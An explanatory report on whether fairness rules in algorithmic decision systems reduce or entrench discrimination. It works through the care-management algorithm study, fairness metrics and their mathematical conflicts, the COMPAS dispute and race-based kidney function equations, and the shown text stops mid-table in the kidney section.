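# Do ethical rules and fairness constraints in AI decision systems reduce discrimination or entrench it?

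## How bias enters decision systems, and the rules meant to remove it

An AI decision system is software that learns from past records to score, rank or sort people. Organisations use these systems to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud investigator. The records come from societies that have treated people unequally, and a system that learns from them can carry that inequality into new decisions. Developers and regulators have responded by writing rules into the systems. Some rules ban certain inputs or require some statistic to be similar for two groups. Others are allocation formulas based on an ethical principle or, for language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), plain-language instructions not to discriminate.

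Researchers disagree about whether fairness rules help the people they are meant to protect. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) reports growing agreement among machine-learning scholars that fair results require giving the algorithm information about race or sex and limiting how it uses that information. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that the most popular constraints "often worsen outcomes for individuals in marginalized groups".

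In a 1996 article reprinted in Stoyanovich's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly disadvantages certain people. A random glitch that affects an applicant with an ethnic surname does not count because it is not systematic. An automated credit adviser that marks down ethnic surnames is biased under this definition, but one that turns down people who keep failing to pay their bills is not.

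### From data to decision

A bank might use a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its developers first choose a population to learn from (past borrowers), a set of inputs (income, payment history, postcode) and a label, the recorded outcome the model will learn to predict, such as default within two years. Training then searches for the function that minimises the average error between its predictions and the labels across the past cases. Errors on a small group have little effect on that average. The developers compare candidate models on records they held back from training and pick one.

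The finished model gives each new applicant a score. A cut-off turns the score into a decision, or into a recommendation that a loan officer can follow or ignore.

Some of the inputs may be protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or nationality. The law forbids or limits treating people differently based on these. Other inputs may be proxies, which are unprotected attributes that carry information about protected ones, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city.

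### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, consider the usual diagnosis of "biased data" too broad to be useful. They illustrate this with two invented engineers. The first builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces because she has too little data on women, and collecting more photographs of women reduces the problem. The second has a model that rates female job candidates lower. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. He already has plenty, and his label is a human rating of each candidate, so more ratings from the same source only teach the model the same pattern.

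Bias can therefore enter through past human decisions used as labels. A label can also mislead without anyone being prejudiced, because it stands in for something harder to record. Police files contain arrests, while the aim is usually to predict crime. If officers patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. Hospital files contain the painkillers a doctor prescribed, not the patient's pain. Researchers call the resulting error label bias. Even a perfectly measured outcome may reflect an injustice. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies.

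Bias can also enter through a system's inputs. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a loan adviser that marks down home addresses in low-income neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Measuring instruments can introduce bias too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics and so across racial groups.

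Bias can also enter through the sample. Data that an app collects through smartphones will under-represent older and poorer people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on some categories of picture from under-represented countries. Representative sampling only partly solves the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still supply only 5% of the examples. A single model fitted to everyone can also work badly for some people, for example when the same illness presents differently in men and women. Developers will not notice these problems if their test data have the same gaps as the training data.

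Some bias appears only after a system is in use. A model built on Boston's population may not suit Indianapolis, a mismatch known as distribution shift. A judge may interpret a risk score in ways its designers didn't model, and *ECHO* (2025) notes that tools designed to assist a decision often end up making it. Earlier decisions also affect the data collected later. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a group it wrongly refuses has no way to show that it would have repaid.

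### The care-management algorithm

One American case shows several of these mechanisms and has unusually complete data. US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examines one of the most widely used tools, drawing on its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

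The software did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in one year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs. The hospital automatically put forward for enrolment everyone above the 97th percentile of the score. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

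The score passed a standard fairness test for predicting cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But it badly understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate their need. Every patient in the sample had insurance, so the authors suggest other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

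To estimate the scale of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Most accounts of the study repeat these figures, which come from a correction made in hindsight, using illness that the hospital had already recorded.

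Because a working system has to make predictions, the study trained three new models. None used race, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The results below are for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of top group | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
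|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it became less accurate depends on which outcome the hospital cares about.

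The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patient records and again found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. When it and the researchers tested a label that combined health with cost on stored records, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 a release to hospitals was still a plan, and the paper has no data on whether patients became healthier. A news report in the AI Incident Database names the manufacturer as Optum, which thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

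This repair did not require an equality constraint. The authors say the algorithm-fitting procedure could stay the same as long as the label changed. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) concludes more cautiously that label bias is fixable "at least in some circumstances". The hospital had records of illness that it could use instead of cost, but a police force has no comparable record of undetected crime.

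### Measures of fairness

The same score was fair when measured against cost but unfair when measured against illness. A model can also be fair by one statistic and unfair by another, even when everyone accepts the label. Suppose a model assesses two groups of 100 people. Group A has 40 true cases, meaning people who have the outcome the model is meant to predict, and group B has 20. In both groups the model catches 75% of the true cases and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else.

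| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| True cases | 40 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 12 | 16 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 42% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | about 29% | about 52% |
| False positive share | 12% | 16% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, and the selection rate is the share that the model flags. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, which is 12 of 42 in group A and 16 of 31 in group B. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. Amsterdam chose this measure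 for its welfare fraud model.

Each common definition of fairness requires one or more of these rows to match across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the model fails it. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the model meets it exactly. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. Predictive parity requires equal false discovery rates, and the model falls far short of it. Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no flags, and requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. The care-management software's scores were calibrated for cost but not for illness.

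American employers also use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 31 divided by 42, or about 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

Which group has grounds to complain depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If they are shortlisted, group B gets fewer places. If they are investigated for fraud, group A faces more investigations, but more innocent people are investigated in group B (16 against 12), and over half of group B's investigations are of innocent people. Better engineering will not make all the rows match, because an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equal false discovery rates when the groups' base rates differ.

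Two other types of definition don't use such group statistics. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for people who are similar in ways relevant to the task, so someone has to decide what counts as similar. Causal definitions forbid the protected attribute from affecting the decision through certain pathways. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues are sceptical of causal definitions, partly because the only algorithm that satisfies one prominent version is often one that makes the same decision for everyone.

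### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule, called blinding or fairness through unawareness, removes protected attributes from the inputs. The care-management software already followed it. Blinding leaves proxies in place, and it may also remove information that would have helped the group it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used health survey data on about 18,000 American adults to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes, treating screening as worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have been screened unnecessarily.

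Coots and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later found that harm to be small. For 94% of people, the recommendation is the same whether or not race is an input. Most of the others are close to the cut-off, where screening makes little difference to them. Adding race increased the benefit by 0.2% on a deliberately simple measure.

Blinding can also backfire when people make the decisions. The American "Ban the Box" campaign sought laws to stop employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage of an application. According to an article by Falaah Arif Khan, Eleni Manis and Julia Stoyanovich in Stoyanovich's reader, field studies found that employers who lacked this information relied on assumptions about groups instead. This hurt young Black men with no record and gave White applicants who had one the benefit of the doubt.

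A second approach changes the data. Developers can collect more examples of a neglected group, pick a better label, or use reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone prefers altering the protected information in the training data to blocking it, because other data will act as proxies for whatever is blocked.

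Developers can instead put the rule into training. They then minimize the average error subject to a condition, for instance that the two groups' selection rates differ by no more than a small amount ε. The condition could use any other row of the table in place of the selection rate. A rule of this kind is a fairness constraint in the strict sense. To enforce it, the developers need to know the protected attribute of each person in the training data, even if the finished model never takes it as an input.

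Post-processing changes a model's outputs but not the model itself, typically by giving each group its own cut-off. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the diabetes data to show how this can harm members of both groups. When the model includes race and uses a single 1.5% cut-off, it recommends screening for 93% of Asian and 76% of White patients. Recommending it for about 85% of each group would require a cut-off near 2.5% for Asian patients and near 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients who need the test would then go without it, and some White patients would take a test they do not need.

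That argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that 1.5% is the right cut-off for everyone. The care-management scores understated Black patients' needs, so a lower cut-off for them would have moved places towards sicker people, which is in effect what the simulated swap did. Limited resources also complicate the argument. In another simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents due in court spends $10,000 on free rides, and its Black residents live farther from the courthouse. If the city spends the money only to raise attendance, 730 more people get to court, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives Black residents half the rides, 710 more people get to court. The researchers decline to call either choice correct, and a city council could reasonably decide that the more even split is worth 20 additional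 missed appearances.

People write allocation formulas directly from an ethical principle, such as helping the sickest first or saving the most years of life, but these formulas can still have the problems above. Coots and colleagues point out that models which rank patients for lung cancer screening by expected life-years gained may be open to label bias, because Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, for reasons that include income and geography, and the ranking may partly reflect those disadvantages.

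For language models, the rule can be written in ordinary prose. An anti-bias prompt is an instruction, given along with the application or claim, that protected attributes must not influence the decision. Developers can also train a model on a written set of principles. Neither method fixes any statistic of the decisions in advance, so only testing can establish how the prompt or principles affect them.

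### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two concepts in American law limit which of these rules an organisation may use. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is a neutral practice whose results differ across groups without adequate justification. According to Cofone, these concepts conflict because a developer must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact.

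Employment law is the strictest example. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests", or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent describes an imaginary fire department whose written exam predicts success well for White candidates and whose field test does so for the others. The city may not weight the two parts differently by race, even with good evidence and good motives. Post-processing with a separate cut-off for each race looks very much like the forbidden practice. When Bent wrote in 2020, it was an open question whether a machine-learning model counts as an "employment related test".

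Scholars also disagreed about how far *Ricci v. DeStefano* applies. In that 2009 case, the Supreme Court held that New Haven had committed disparate treatment by refusing to certify the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it worried about their racially disparate impact. On one reading, an employer that adjusts its algorithm after seeing lopsided results also risks committing disparate treatment.

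The disparate impact doctrine also has a gap. An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, and a model's ability to predict good employees already provides much of that defence. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) traces such difficulties to a conflict between two theories of the purpose of discrimination law. Anticlassification holds that decisions should not sort individuals by race or sex, while antisubordination holds that the law should improve the position of oppressed groups. A race-specific cut-off that helps Black applicants violates anticlassification but may be the right policy under antisubordination.

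### What counts as reducing or entrenching

A rule reduces discrimination when it gets members of the disadvantaged group more of the places, loans or treatment that their need or merit warrants, or spares them undeserved investigations and refusals. It entrenches discrimination when it deepens their disadvantage, or when it leaves the disadvantage in place but lets the organisation present its decisions as fair. An improved fairness measure is not evidence of either outcome. In the worked table, an employer could reach demographic parity by cutting group A's selections from 42 to 31, without selecting any more people from group B. This is known as levelling down.

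Whether a rule appears to reduce discrimination also depends on whether it is compared with the same system without the rule or with the human process that the system replaced. The care-management study contains part of each comparison. A label based on illness clearly gave more places to Black patients than the cost-based software did. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected very little of the software's bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with the same scores and 26.9% if they had chosen the sickest among them. But those doctors were already working from the software's scores. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whom they would have enrolled without any score, so it remains unknown whether the uncorrected software was better or worse for Black patients than a doctor's unaided judgement.

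## Criminal risk scores and the conflict between fairness definitions

The invented model in the worked table met equalized odds but fell far short of predictive parity. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a real system with the opposite profile, became the subject of a public dispute in 2016. It is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts use such scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and sometimes in sentencing and parole.

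### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race, to give each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, designed the general reoffending scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Not every offence can be observed, so in practice the label is a new arrest.

The news organisation ProPublica collected the risk scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to score 5 or above, which ProPublica counted as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed 6,150 of the same records, and the results imply false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Differences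 in age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjustment for these factors, and 1.7 times as high afterwards.

Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended. This is called predictive parity, and Chouldechova's analysis confirms it at the cut-off ProPublica used. The scores were also roughly calibrated. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again.

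ProPublica and Northpointe had both read the records correctly. A judge deciding how far to trust a high score needs Northpointe's measure, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

Chouldechova calculates how the gap in false positive rates would affect penalties under a simple rule that gives the longest permitted penalty for a high score and the shortest for a low one. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races equals the difference between the longest and shortest penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added one year, then at the Broward rates Black defendants who do not reoffend would receive penalties about 11 weeks longer on average than their white counterparts.

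### Why the measures conflict

The two findings had to occur together for arithmetic reasons. Let p be a group's base rate and FPR its false positive rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of people wrongly flagged is therefore pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

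FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is the calculation for a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 280 |
| Everyone flagged | 583 | 467 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 187 |
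| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 31% |

In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind. A developer could keep the PPVs equal and also match the false positive rates, but the score would then miss more reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova estimates that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Giving up exact predictive parity requires less of a trade-off, since even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates. Developers can do this by using a different cut-off for each race, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best option in some cases.

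In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of reoffenders is equal across groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend is equal across groups. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

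A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. For given x and y, only one value of p solves this equation, so the two groups must have the same base rate unless x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The theorem applies to human judgements of risk as well as to software.

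Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a model can satisfy both only if base rates are equal or its decisions are unrelated to the outcome. In their invented example, a bank shortlists 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in each of two age groups. The bank satisfies both definitions, but its shortlist is no better than a random draw. The researchers recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use because it requires no reliable record of the outcome. The same kind of conflict arose with Amsterdam's welfare fraud model.

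Developers can still improve several measures together, even though these theorems rule out equality on all of them at once. Suppose better data raised the PPV in the table from 60% to 80% for both groups and left the FNR at 30%. The false positive rates would fall from 47% and 31% to about 18% and 12%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 16 percentage points to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

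### The case against constraints

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that equalising detention rates or false positive rates across races reduces public safety. They weigh the violent crime that pretrial detention prevents against the drawbacks of locking people up. If detaining one person is as bad as c violent crimes, then detaining someone whose probability of committing a violent crime is q brings a net gain of q − c. The best policy is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. If the law required either rate to be equal, the best policy would use a separate cut-off for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

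To estimate the trade-off, the researchers trained their own risk model, without race, on records of 3,377 Broward defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then simulated policies that each detained 30% of defendants and compared them with a single cut-off for everyone. In the table, "low-risk" detainees are those who would have gone free under the single cut-off.

| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
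|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person in jail means a higher-risk person goes free. However, the single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

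The researchers see gaps in false positive rates as weak evidence of discrimination, because a group's false positive rate depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on the cut-off. Two groups with the same average risk can have different false positive rates under the same rule if more people in one group have very high risks.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not think calibration proves fairness either. They imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores arrests for white defendants and gives them all the average of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants go to jail. The researchers found no evidence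 that any organisation had done this deliberately, but they warn that carelessness could have similar effects.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, including Sharad Goel, one of the same researchers, go further and argue that constraints can hurt the groups they are meant to protect. In their diabetes example, equalising error rates does the same kind of harm as equalising screening rates. It requires a higher cut-off for Asian patients, so screening misses 0.7% of Asian patients with diabetes, up from less than 0.1%.

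This argument applies only partly to bail. A higher cut-off for Asian patients denies some of them the benefit of screening, whereas a higher cut-off for Black defendants spares some of them detention. The people directly harmed are white defendants whom a court would otherwise have released. Black residents could still be worse off if the additional crime fell mainly on them, but the Broward simulation did not estimate who the victims would be.

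Race-specific cut-offs would also probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce wrongful detentions, such as collecting better data, raising the cut-off for everyone or replacing jail with community supervision.

### Arrest as a biased label

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people without a new arrest may therefore have reoffended. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A score that predicts arrest perfectly would then overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and a constraint that lowered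 Black defendants' scores might correct that error.

The evidence of unequal arrests is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that arrest is an imperfect label but consider it more reliable for violent crime, where the racial mix of arrests matches victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, citing studies that account for neighbourhood conditions and do not find higher rates of violent offending among Black people. The objection is therefore strongest against COMPAS's general scale, which counts any new misdemeanour or felony, and weaker against the cost estimates above, which used only arrests for violent crime.

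The idea that a constraint can correct bad labels has a mathematical basis. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a simplified selection problem such as hiring or lending. In their model, the records of the advantaged group are accurate, but some successful people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the records or are recorded as failures. The true base rates are equal, and the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both.

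An ordinary model trained on such records may reject all of group B. Suppose the best rule is right two-thirds of the time, so of every nine people it would select from group B, six succeed and three fail. If only a third of group B's successes stay in the data, the data contain two successes and three failures for those nine people. The model then makes fewer recorded errors by rejecting all five remaining people than by selecting them.

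Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can prevent this. A model that rejected everyone in B would also have to reject everyone in A, where it would make many more recorded errors. The best rule still satisfies the constraint on the biased records, because the lost successes are a random sample of all B's successes. When the only problem is missing successes, training under the constraint recovers the best rule if

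(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and β is the share of B's successes that stay in the data. If B is a quarter of the population, any error rate below one third is low enough, however few successes remain. A similar condition covers mislabelled successes.

Other rules are less dependable. Equalized odds works when successes are missing but fails when they are mislabelled. Demographic parity fails when successes are missing, even if the best rule makes no errors. Reweighting can handle either problem alone but may fail when both occur. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to other data and model types, provided the most accurate model was fair and robust to begin with.

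This theory is hard to apply to COMPAS. Blum and Stangl assume that both groups have the same true base rate. They think this is plausible for some crimes, but it is a large part of what the two sides dispute. They also assume that the advantaged group's records are accurate. If police overlook more white offenders, the errors are in white defendants' records, and the proof does not cover that case.

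### A test of the cost of fairness

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested constraints on the COMPAS data. They first compared Black defendants with others who had similar recorded characteristics and found that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

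The paper concludes that common AI models amplify the bias in their training data. But this dataset contains COMPAS's scores and has no record of who reoffended. The test therefore shows that a second model exaggerated a gap in COMPAS's scores, but it does not show that COMPAS exaggerates a gap in arrests.

Next they trained a series of models with increasing pressure towards demographic parity and chose the one that came closest to it. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. They also compared the models' predictions with actual arrests, using a follow-up dataset with two years of records. The table gives their counts for 1,244 people.

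| | Black defendants, no constraint | Black defendants, parity | Others, no constraint | Others, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| High-risk label | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| High-risk label, no new arrest | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model wrongly labels almost no one high risk, but only because it puts about 98% of each group in the low-risk category. It therefore misses 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest, compared with 231 for the unconstrained model. A court could achieve the same parity without the tool by treating everyone as low risk.

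Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that these additional misses are not necessarily harmful. If arrests overstate Black people's offending, a constraint that corrects only for that bias does not reduce safety. They acknowledge that a constraint could also overcorrect, and their data cannot show whether it does because nobody recorded true offending. Arrest bias against Black people also cannot justify a model overlooking 171 of the 179 other people with a new arrest.

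A second version, trained for equalized odds, was less extreme. The share with a high-risk label fell from 48% to 25% among Black defendants and from 22% to 10% among others. False positive rates fell from 27% to 8% and from 10% to 3%, respectively, while the share of reoffenders missed rose from 24% to 51% and from 50% to 72%. A stricter cut-off for everyone would do roughly the same. That may be good policy, but it doesn't require a fairness constraint. The 2017 simulation held the number of detainees fixed, so its figures are the better guide to the downside of a constraint by itself, at least for violent crime.

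### Judges who receive scores

A score affects a defendant only through how a court uses it, and without a score, a judge usually makes their own estimate. Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which statistical tools predict reoffending better than professionals do. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that people with no training in criminal justice do about as well.

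In one Virginia experiment, researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and the people released were less risky on average. These averages don't show whether Black defendants benefited equally.

Kentucky's results were less encouraging after a law, HB 463, made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, summarised by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. Before the law, courts were about 8 percentage points more likely to detain rural defendants than those in cities and suburbs. Rural areas responded more strongly to the law, while the release rate elsewhere fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. Eventually,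 rural defendants became less likely to be detained than the others.

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges could see a risk score but did not have to follow it. Judges changed their sentencing at first but later relied on the tool less. If they had followed it strictly, defendants would have been much less likely to go to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. Defendants under 23 received sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score. Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, even after the researchers accounted for the judge and the sentence the guidelines recommended. A fairness constraint on the score would not remove this racial gap, because it arises among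 people whose scores are already equal.

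## Organ and vaccine allocation formulas

Hospitals and transplant services more often start from an ethical principle and write a formula to apply it, whereas the COMPAS dispute was about which statistic should be equal across races. The formula can fail because the principle is unfair, or because the principle is sound but the variables measure it badly, as when the care-management algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness.

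Most of the formulas in this section are not AI. The US kidney waiting list follows written rules and uses an estimate of kidney function that doctors can work out on a calculator, although researchers derived the formula for that estimate from patient data. Stanford Medicine's vaccine formula was reportedly a calculation from staff members' ages and work locations, not a model trained on past cases. The UK's liver score comes closest to AI because it predicts each patient's survival with statistical models fitted to past patients' records.

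### The kidney function equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood, in millilitres per minute. It is normally above 90 in adults under 60, and patients below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Laboratories usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail.

The estimate helps determine when a patient's wait for a transplant officially begins. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the US waiting list. Adults start accruing waiting time once a transplant centre has registered them and their GFR is 20 or lower (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*). Time on regular dialysis also counts, even before registration. In general, the earlier a patient's waiting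 time starts, the sooner they get a kidney.

For more than two decades the estimate also depended on race. Researchers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher average creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function, so they added a multiplier for Black patients. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to a 1999 equation and says it relied partly on studies with few Black patients. *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney research institute (NIDDK), gives the multiplier as 1.212 in one older equation and 1.159 in the 2009 equation that later became the most common.

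Consider a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 2.8 milligrams per decilitre. If she is not Black, the 2009 equation gives:

141 × (2.8 ÷ 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^55 × 1.018 ≈ 18

She qualifies for waiting time unless she is Black, in which case the equation multiplies her result by 1.159, raising it to about 21, which is too high to qualify. Her creatinine would then have to rise to about 2.9 before her waiting time could start, whereas other women her age qualified at 2.6. If that rise took a year or two, she would be that far behind in the queue.

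Waiting time could start at the same threshold for everyone, a kidney function of 20. The multiplier affected only the measurement of kidney function. Its designers wanted to make that measurement more accurate for Black patients, and it was more accurate in the data they used to build the equation.

In 2021 researchers published an equation that omits race. The version in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives the woman in the example an estimate of about 19, whatever her race. The OPTN banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022.

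But removing race did not make the errors equal. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* compares the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median errors, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size. Cystatin C is another substance laboratories can measure in blood.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
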